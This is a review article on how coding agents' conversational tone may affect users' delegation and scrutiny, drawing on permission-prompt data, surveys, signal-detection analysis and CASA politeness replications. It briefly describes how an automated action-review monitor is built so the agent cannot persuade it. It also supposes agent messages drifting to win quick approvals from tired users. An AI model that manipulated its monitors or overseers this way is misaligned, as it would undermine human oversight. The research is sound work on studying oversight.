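# How the conversational style of coding agents affects how much users delegate

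## What coding agents say and what users hand over to them

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out software tasks. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent works for minutes or hours, printing short messages about its progress. Many of these messages sound like a colleague's, with "I" and "we", an apology when a test fails and thanks at the end.

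Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. A human-like cue is a single feature of wording or design that encourages people to do this, such as "I" or "sorry". Conversational framing is the way these cues together present an agent as a speaker in its messages. Output in a plain register has no human-like cues, for example "Test failed" instead of "Unfortunately, my test failed".

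If a coding agent talks like a colleague, users may take it for a capable partner. They may then hand it more work, approve its actions more readily and read its code less closely, and so miss its mistakes. Few researchers have tested this in experiments with real coding agents.

### One session in two registers

In an invented example, an online shop applies voucher discounts twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. Before the agent prints its first message, the developer has already decided to hand over the task and to let the agent take some kinds of action without asking. A permission prompt is the agent's request for the user's approval before a single action, and auto-approve is a setting that lets actions run without one. The session below has two versions that give the same facts, and in both the agent asks before it acts.

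| Point in the session | Conversational register | Plain register | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Nice find! I can see what's going on: we apply the voucher in both `cart.py` and `checkout.py`. I'd love to remove the call in `checkout.py` and add one test. Sound good?" | "Two files apply the voucher: `cart.py` and `checkout.py`. Plan: remove the call in `checkout.py`, add one test. Approve?" | Approve the plan, change it or refuse it |
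| Permission prompt | "I need a clean slate before I test, so I'd like to run `make reset-db`, which deletes and rebuilds the test database. Is that okay with you?" | "Next command: `make reset-db`. Deletes and rebuilds the test database. Approve?" | Allow the command or refuse it |
| Edit | "There we go! I'd like to delete line 88 of `checkout.py`. Happy with that?" | "Edit: delete line 88 of `checkout.py`. Approve?" | Allow the edit or refuse it |
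| Test run | "I'm so sorry, my new test failed! I rounded the expected total wrongly. Let me fix that." | "New test failed. Cause: wrong rounding in the expected total. Correcting the test." | Let the agent go on or interrupt it |
| Final report | "All done, and thanks for your patience! All 42 tests pass. I haven't run the payment tests, because they need network access." | "42 tests pass. Payment tests not run: no network access." | Accept the work, read the changed lines, or run the payment tests first |

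The dangerous step is running `make reset-db`. Both messages refer to a test database, but a line in a configuration file determines which database the command resets. If somebody has pointed that line at the shop's live database, the command deletes the orders. The developer can check the file first or press "yes" without checking.

Real products have the same decision points, though users now encounter fewer of them. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and switch to "auto mode", approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode in March 2026, Claude Code still prompted the user by default for every file write and shell command. Current versions start in auto mode. Codex's "Auto" preset is similar. According to OpenAI's *Agent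 approvals & security*, it lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but Codex needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

Under today's defaults, the decisions in the middle rows of the table may never reach the developer. That leaves the choice of mode, the plan (if there is one) and the final report, each of which covers far more work than a single prompt did. If wording affects those few decisions, it would matter more than the same effect on one command.

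### Three families of cues

The left-hand version uses three kinds of cues. First-person wording includes "I", "my", "we" and "let me". Expressions of feeling include apologies, "unfortunately" and "I'd love to". Persona covers anything that gives the agent a character, such as a name, warmth, praise for the user or a sense of humour.

Some researchers have made more detailed lists. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression in 395 outputs that people had described as human-like or harmful. Several of them, such as claims to a body or a right to privacy, would rarely come up in a bug fix. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts ChatGPT's answers into 17 behaviours. The boundaries between types are not sharp. Karami and colleagues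 classify "I apologize for the confusion" as social etiquette, for instance, rather than emotion. One short sentence can also belong to several families. "I'm so sorry, my new test failed!" contains an apology and two first-person words. An experiment that compares a chatty agent with a terse one therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one family.

In one count, first-person wording was far more common than expressions of feeling or pleasantries. In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) sent 30 programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 with no instructions about style. A pattern-matching program found 1,233 human-like markers in 390 short conversations, about three per conversation. Of these, 735 were first-person words, 119 expressed feeling and 78 were greetings or pleasantries. Most of the rest were conversational openers ("So the issue is") and hedges. The proportions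 may differ in a working agent, because the model is now old and it only answered questions about code and could not edit files or run commands.

Some of this voice is a product decision. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a standard instruction to write in a "friendly coding teammate tone", and asks that progress messages sound like a "real person pairing" and avoid "log voice". Its "Friendly" personality calls for "we" and "let's". According to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, users can choose Friendly, Pragmatic or None, and can add an animated pet whose sample message reads "I found a tiny loose thread in settings. Want me to tug it?" OpenAI also advises developers to treat Codex "more like a teammate". Choosing None probably does not produce a plain style, since Miller's model also had no personality instructions and still averaged nearly two first-person words per conversation.

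### Cues that carry information

"I haven't run the payment tests" and "thanks for your patience" both sound human, but only the first gives the developer information about the code. A simple test is to delete the words and check whether the user now knows less about what the agent did. By this test, "thanks for your patience" can be cut entirely, but only the "I" can be cut from the first sentence.

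When a coding agent says "I'm not sure this handles refunds," it suggests a mind aware of its own limits, but it also tells the user what to check. DeVrio and colleagues note that such wording may help people avoid over-relying on wrong answers, but that it also makes the system look like a good judge of its own limitations. Removing the wording because it sounds human may also remove the warning.

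Conversely, a phrase such as "I've checked this thoroughly" can sound informative but give the user nothing to inspect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) distinguish chatbot language that merely suggests evidence from material a user can open. Of 368,644 chatbot answers that users replied to, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written web address. For a coding agent, the material a user could open would be the test log or the list of changed lines.

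Miller contrasts "I've fixed the bug", which implies that somebody has verified the fix, with "Applied patch to line 42", which invites the user to verify it. The second message drops the "I" but also names a line. If an experiment found that users checked more after reading it, the missing "I" might not be the cause.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Five terms describe the user's side of the interaction. Delegation is handing a task, and the authority to act on it, to an agent. The developer delegates by making the request and again by choosing a mode. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what one needs when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting it act, as when the developer allows `make reset-db`. Scrutiny is the checking a user does before approving an action or accepting a result, such as opening the configuration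 file. Appropriate reliance is accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Here, the developer would allow the command if the file names a test database and refuse it if the file names the live one.

Biswas and Lin use "scrutiny" more narrowly, to mean that the user's next message disputes the answer or asks for support for it. This definition works for chat logs, but developers can check an agent's work without typing anything to it, by reading the changed lines or running the program. In a chat log, that would count as acceptance.

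The claim that a friendly tone weakens oversight depends on three steps. Human-like cues lead the user to treat the software somewhat like a person, this social response raises trust, and higher trust leads to more delegation or less scrutiny. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Wording could also affect oversight without a social response or a change in trust, for example if a long, pleasant message leaves the user less time to review the code.

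Many experiments measure only trust, with a questionnaire. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that reliance needs a different instrument because it is a behaviour that researchers can observe directly, whereas trust is an attitude they have to ask about. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of older automation that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

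An experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that people can change how much they rely on an automated aid without reliably changing how much they say they trust it. Participants judged whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. For one group the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 pictures; for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten pictures, participants rated the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Among the 80 people whose data the researchers kept, these ratings showed no reliable change in either group, but people switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The effect was modest, and only the difference between the groups' trends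 was statistically significant.

Trust scores can still be useful. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and found that people who had more trust in an automated system's performance looked at it less often. Trust in how the system works, or in the purpose behind it, showed no such link. A warm tone might well raise trust in a system's purpose more than trust in its performance, and in that case a higher overall trust score would be a poor guide to how much users check. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists perceived reliability, task difficulty and the user's confidence among the other factors that affect reliance.

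### Approving more, or telling less well

If an experiment finds that users of the conversational agent let more bad actions through, they may have become more willing to approve actions in general, or worse at telling good actions from bad ones. Signal detection theory can be used to distinguish these two effects, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to the human monitoring of AI systems.

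In the theory each proposed action gives the user some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the user rejects the action when the evidence passes a threshold. A hit is the rejection of a bad action. A false alarm is the rejection of a good one. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the evidence from bad actions and the evidence from good ones:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

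The function z converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A d' of 0 means the user cannot tell good from bad. A separate measure, c, describes the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives it as minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. A positive c here means the user is reluctant to reject.

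The numbers below are invented. Users review 50 bad and 50 good actions, first in the plain register and then in the conversational one. The last two rows show two possible results for the conversational register.

| | Bad actions rejected | Good actions rejected | Total approvals | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain register | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Conversational, threshold shift | 30 of 50 (60%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 66 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
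| Conversational, loss of sensitivity | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 | 0.51 | 0 |

In both cases, users approve ten more bad actions with the conversational wording. If the wording shifts their threshold, they approve more of everything but still tell good actions from bad as well as before. If it reduces their sensitivity, the number of approvals stays the same, so anyone who watched only the approval rate would conclude that wording had no effect. A reminder of what is at stake might move a threshold back, but it would do little for users who no longer look at the evidence or cannot see it, as in the default view of the Codex app, which OpenAI says leaves out the specific commands the agent runs.

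A shift in a user's threshold for rejecting an agent's actions is not always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and the best threshold depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 95 actions in 100 are good and both errors are equally harmful, users should reject an action only when the evidence is at least 19 times likelier to come from a bad action than from a good one. If missing a bad action does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, they should reject when the evidence is at least as likely to come from a bad action as from a good one. A friendly tone might move an overly suspicious user closer to the best threshold, but only by luck, because the tone contains no information about how common bad actions are or how much harm errors do.

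Studies define a "hit" differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If a hit instead means rejecting incorrect advice and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice, d' stays the same but c changes sign, so a reader who overlooks the difference will mistake lenient users for strict ones.

The method is unreliable for users who approve everything. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, which makes z infinite, so the usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. With 50 bad and 50 good actions, this gives d' = 0. With a more realistic mix of 5 bad and 95 good, it gives these users a d' of about 1.2, even if they never read a prompt. An experiment on wording therefore needs many bad actions and users who reject at least some of them.

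## How closely users check what coding agents do

Users already check little of what coding agents do, so any reduction from conversational framing would start from a low level. Anthropic published the largest direct test of how closely users check in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would start in auto mode by default.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

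Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, and no real harm was possible because the vendor had changed only the text on the screen. People with nothing to lose may approve a command they would refuse at work. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall may reflect who got that far. Anthropic also had a product to support, and its announcement says the automated check blocked most of the commands the testers let through.

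The result includes a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the testers were reluctant to refuse anything or unable to tell good commands from bad. Ordinary Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, which is only a guess, their sensitivity (d') was about 0.8 and their threshold for refusing (c) was about 1.5, meaning they were both poor at telling commands apart and very reluctant to refuse. Even under that assumption, the fall in the hit rate over the session is ambiguous. If the rejection rate for harmless commands fell from 3% to 0.5%, the testers' threshold rose and their sensitivity stayed the same. If that rate stayed at 3%, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2.

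People can catch a much larger share of bad actions when those actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated everyday agent that handled things like email and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually stopped about 60% of those seven. However, they had only 18 prompts and had first practised judging examples of risky actions. A developer who meets one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones has a much harder job.

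### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same announcement. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". These rates don't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. However, the tester study suggests that many of these approvals involve little reading.

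Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule covered any shell command for 5% of users. Another 43% had exempted interpreters such as Python, which in practice is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

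Plans get a different reception. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them.

### Lost vigilance or a change of method

Users delegate more to coding agents as they gain experience, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by their number of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

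Anthropic attributes this to a change in how experienced users oversee agents. A newcomer who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning together with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the result. This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, because someone who stops reading permission prompts may still be doing all four.

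Other explanations also fit the usage figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who started, and may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning.

Interruptions are also a poor substitute for checking individual commands. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes heading in the wrong direction, but it usually comes too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

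Experience with coding agents does not seem to make users better at finding errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents showed no relation to success. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment tested how well people check finished code, so it is only indirect evidence about how they handle permission prompts.

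### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found no sign that those who grant more autonomy make up for it with other checks. They tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not report more safeguards. The results don't support the idea that experienced users have swapped one kind of checking for another.

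The survey asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% often let some kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. Even for the riskiest requests, 21% of all respondents often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely, and 36% did so for access to the internet or outside tools.

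Developers who review code carefully may see the code as what they are responsible for, and a deleted file or leaked password may leave no trace in it. But one habit did carry over to checking agents' actions. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

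Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing, on a scale of one to five. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern across activities. A developer who lets an agent write tests unsupervised is therefore likely to give it a fair amount of autonomy in security work too. Because developers differ this much to begin with, an experiment on wording will miss a modest effect of tone unless it is large or shows each person both versions.

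Developers who knew about the dangers of agents reported checking them less. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven action types. These results do not establish that awareness causes carelessness, because the survey took place at one point in time and developers who often approve actions without close review may have learned about incidents by having one.

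The survey results are all self-reported. The survey did not ask which actions people had already exempted from prompts, and it is sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command quickly. Still, the reasons developers gave for stepping in match the usage data. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task, while only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

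### What decides a permission

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked what people look for when a prompt gets their attention. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Effect on the decision | Conditions and requests (share of the 107 respondents) |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access (98.1%), isolated environment (82.2%), clearly limited scope (81.3%), trust in the tool or its vendor (57.0%) |
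| Less likely to grant | Deleting files (69.2%), a request that does not match the task (67.3%) |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), administrator rights (56.1%), deletion (23.4%) |

These criteria are reasonable, and most of them concern the action and where it takes place. The list doesn't include how the agent talks, but that is only weak evidence that it has no effect, since people are often unaware of what sways them. The agent's wording could also influence two of the criteria. Users deciding whether a request fits the task will often rely on the agent's explanation of why it needs the command, and a pleasant persona might raise their trust in the tool.

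Users with good criteria may still not apply them. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. In Anthropic's test, which involved different people, fewer than one in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command. Some respondents who believe they read carefully may therefore be mistaken, although 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

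A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because users may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline, and a tool that learned from those approvals would stop asking for permission.

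### Habituation

Habituation can explain part of this decline without reference to trust or tone. *When information security depends on font size* quotes earlier research that defines it as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* gives a stricter definition that excludes decreases caused by tired senses or muscles, and notes that researchers have studied habituation in animals and even plants. Habituation does not require a human-like cue, so a developer can stop reading "Next command: `make reset-db`" as easily as a friendly request to run it.

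The evidence on computer messages predates coding agents and comes mostly from security warnings. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes signs of habituation in both behaviour and the brain's response. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. People may even be habituated to a new warning if it looks like ones they know.

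This last point may help explain why about 83% of the testers in Anthropic's test let the command through even early on. Habituation during the session could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not that high initial rate. Some testers may have already formed the habit in other software, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

A sensible user would also become more lenient after fifty harmless prompts, because the next one is probably harmless too. This could also explain behaviour with pull requests, the code changes that agents submit for review, where *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approve more and comment less as they gain experience. But leniency does not fully account for the tester study. Even a lenient user should reject a clearly dangerous command after reading it, so many of the testers probably did not read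 it.

A visible failure can make users check more carefully again, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One group had twelve people and the other had six, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

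Wording cannot influence users who have become habituated to permission prompts and no longer read them, so the tone of the sixtieth prompt probably matters very little. If only 5% of users still catch a dangerous command, a friendlier tone can lower that share by at most five percentage points. An experiment that tested wording only late in a long session could therefore miss a real effect at the start.

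### What automated approval leaves to the user

Companies have responded by removing most of these prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving individual actions as "already showing strain", and reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere generally go to the model that reviews actions. If that model blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The code editor Cursor has a similar mode, in which only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at all.

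The decisions left to users are mostly about what to do, which were already the ones they cared about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. Each user message set off around ten actions.

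Besides reading plans and final reports, users also answer the agent's questions. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

An agent's wording can influence users more in plans, questions and reports than in permission prompts. A permission prompt shows the command itself, so a knowledgeable user can judge it without relying on the agent's description. A plan describes, in the agent's own words, work that hasn't been done yet. When asking a question, the agent can present one option more warmly than another, and when writing a report, it chooses which problems to put first. Users also seem to read these messages, and tone can affect them only if they do.

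The 39% rejection rate is a sign of that attention but does not show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans. Users often reject a plan because they want something different, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command. To find out how well people check plans, researchers would have to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands.

The model that runs Anthropic's automated check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call". The model was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when the developers left in the agent's prose and the output of its tools. This result is not direct evidence about people, but users in auto mode, unlike the model, have plenty of the agent's prose to read and few of its commands.

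Habituation and wording could also interact. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident, denser or easier to skim as the user shows signs of fatigue. Messages might change in this way without anyone intending it, for instance if the agent's training rewarded messages that users approved quickly.

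## Whether people treat software as a social partner

Writing plans and reports in a colleague's tone can earn a coding agent extra trust only if users respond to software somewhat as they would to a person. The main theory of such responses dates from the early 1990s. The best-known experiment testing it found a large effect, but a close replication a generation later found none.

### Social rules without belief

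Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know a computer is not a person. Researchers call this theory "computers are social actors" (CASA). A program that uses language, takes turns and gives instruction provides enough cues to trigger habits people learned with each other, such as sparing someone's feelings. They attributed this to evolution. For most of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain treats doubtful cases as human. People can reason their way out of this response, but that takes effort, and they tend not to when tired or busy.

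In other experiments from the 1990s, people rated a computer more favourably after hearing that it was on their team, and they preferred computers that flattered them, according to *Building a Stronger CASA*, a review by Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020). If those results carry over to coding agents, OpenAI's advice to treat Codex "more like a teammate" and an agent's "Nice find!" could both influence even developers who don't believe software has feelings.

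Treating software as a social partner is different from believing it is human. Reeves and Nass thought that few people sincerely believe a machine is human, and Nass and Moon, in *Machines and mindlessness* (2000), concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain their results. According to *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to explain what something is doing, and when they want social contact. An agent that writes "I" would bring knowledge about humans to a developer's mind, a puzzling edit would make the developer want an explanation ("it got confused"), and a long day of working alone would make them want company.

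The two accounts differ on expertise. If the social response is automatic, it should appear in almost everyone, and Reeves and Nass reported it even in technology experts. On the three-factor account, people should vary, and a developer who knows how language models work has other knowledge to draw on. *Who Sees Human?* supports the idea of stable differences between people, reporting that a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise predicts how much they trust an agent and how much responsibility they give it.

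Researchers can use a questionnaire to look for a belief, but it will miss a habit that people are unaware of. In practice, belief and habit are hard to tell apart. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) describes an experiment in which people judged a health website in human terms without consciously believing it was human. According to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, earlier findings on which process drives social responses are mixed.

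### The politeness experiment

The best-known test of the theory is based on the social rule that people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. Each participant used a computer that presented 20 facts about American life and then gave a multiple-choice test. The program told everyone that they had answered the same 8 of 12 questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching after each question. Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on an identical one elsewhere.

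People who rated a computer on that same computer gave it higher ratings than people who rated it on a different one. When Reeves and Nass explained afterwards that they had predicted politeness towards the computer, all the participants denied that they had been polite to a machine or ever would be. None said they had been thinking of the programmer. Those who had used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so a wish to spare the programmer's feelings would not explain the difference. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) found that people also gave higher ratings on the same computer than on paper, and they repeated the result in a second study, in which 30 people used a computer that spoke.

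Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment at a Dutch university, following the published scripts but using a modern desktop computer. The 132 participants had an average age of 22.7.

| | Original (10 people per condition) | Heyselaar's replication (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
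| Spread of answers on the same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers on a different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The spread of answers matters because polite people tend to answer alike, while frank people's answers vary more. Both measures showed signs of politeness in the original study, but neither did in the replication.

The original difference in ratings was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. In the replication, it was 0.03, plus or minus about a third of a standard deviation. This rules out an effect close to the size of the original, but not a small one.

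### Explaining the missing effect

Heyselaar's main explanation is that the novelty has worn off. The original participants used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a machine that praised itself was new to them. Heyselaar cites a study in which people chatted with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less believable each time. In other studies, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks.

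Heyselaar also sorts earlier experiments by whether the technology was new at the time. People responded socially to a voice navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This is weak evidence because Heyselaar already knew the results when sorting the experiments. It is also hard to see why a chatbot was old technology in 2003 if spoken navigation was still new in 2005.

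A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found the effect in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but not in adults aged 18 to 29. It gives familiarity as the likely cause. However, people in their forties have generally used computers for longer than people in their twenties, so if familiarity came from years of use, the older group should respond less. The explanation works better if familiarity means having grown up with software that greets and congratulates its users. In that case, heavy use in adulthood might not remove the response.

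Cloud computing offers a different explanation. People now often assume that all their devices share data, so participants who moved to the second computer may have thought that the first would still receive their verdict, and may have been polite on both. The scores fit this idea fairly well, since both averages in the replication are close to the original's polite score of 5.6 and far from its frank score of 4.5, but comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is risky. The age difference also fits, if younger people are quicker to assume that machines share data. A paper questionnaire would have been a better test, because nobody expects a computer to receive answers written on paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

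A smartphone version of the experiment, which Gambino and colleagues count as support for the theory, is just as ambiguous. The 108 participants rated a phone that had tutored them, answering on that phone, on another phone the researchers supplied, or on their own. Ratings given on the two supplied phones, the comparison closest to the original experiment, did not reliably differ. Ratings were reliably lower only when people answered on their own phones. People may have been polite to the phone that tutored them, or they may have felt freer to criticise it on a device the researchers did not control.

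The original result may also have been a fluke, or a real effect that chance greatly exaggerated. With ten people per condition, a difference has to be nearly one standard deviation to be statistically significant, so a small true effect can reach significance only when chance exaggerates it. Several studies found the same pattern, with text, paper and voice, but all were small and came from Nass's group. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 work, a 2020 experiment with robots, which failed. If the result in older adults holds up, the effect was probably not a complete fluke.

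When people respond socially to a computer, they may respond less strongly than they would to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to appease and defer to an interviewer when it was presented as human than when it was presented as a computer.

The effect seems to have shrunk but not disappeared with chatbots, which have many more human-like cues than the 1990s tutor. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on giving a company's chatbot a "conversational human voice". The style still increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody, which in turn improved people's opinion of the brand. Most effects were smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm the chatbot seemed. Fading novelty could explain the smaller effects, but repeated experiments often find smaller effects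 anyway because striking first results are more likely to be published. The study measured attitudes, so it does not show whether the style would lead people to check the chatbot's work less.

Together, these results suggest that young adults no longer show much politeness to a plain desktop program. The results do not establish why, or how people treat software that talks as fluently as a coding agent.

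### A computer that never wrote "I"

The tutor in the original experiment called itself "this computer", never "I". It used no names, no pictures and no language that suggested emotions. Apart from its self-praise, its messages were about as plain as a coding agent's.

First-person wording therefore cannot have caused the original result. Reeves and Nass also found the same differences with a human voice as with text, and concluded that people need very little encouragement to respond socially. If they were right, rewording an agent's messages, for example to remove "I" or "sorry", would not stop users from responding to it socially, because the agent would still use language, take turns and do a job that people used to do.

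The theory also supports the worry about friendly agents less than it might seem to. If a plain agent already produces a full social response, a chatty one adds little, except through particular acts such as praising the user.

Heyselaar's replication suggests the opposite. If a plain program no longer produces a social response, the extra cues in a conversational agent may be what restores it, and removing them could make a difference. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) takes this view, arguing that people have become more used to technology and that "a bare terminal" is no longer enough to produce a social response. However, the paper interprets Heyselaar's result and does not measure the effect separately. Its argument is also of little help in judging Claude Code's command-line version, which runs in a terminal but can write friendly sentences there.

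### What daily use should change

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A developer may use a coding agent every day for a year, and the agent adapts its replies to the work.

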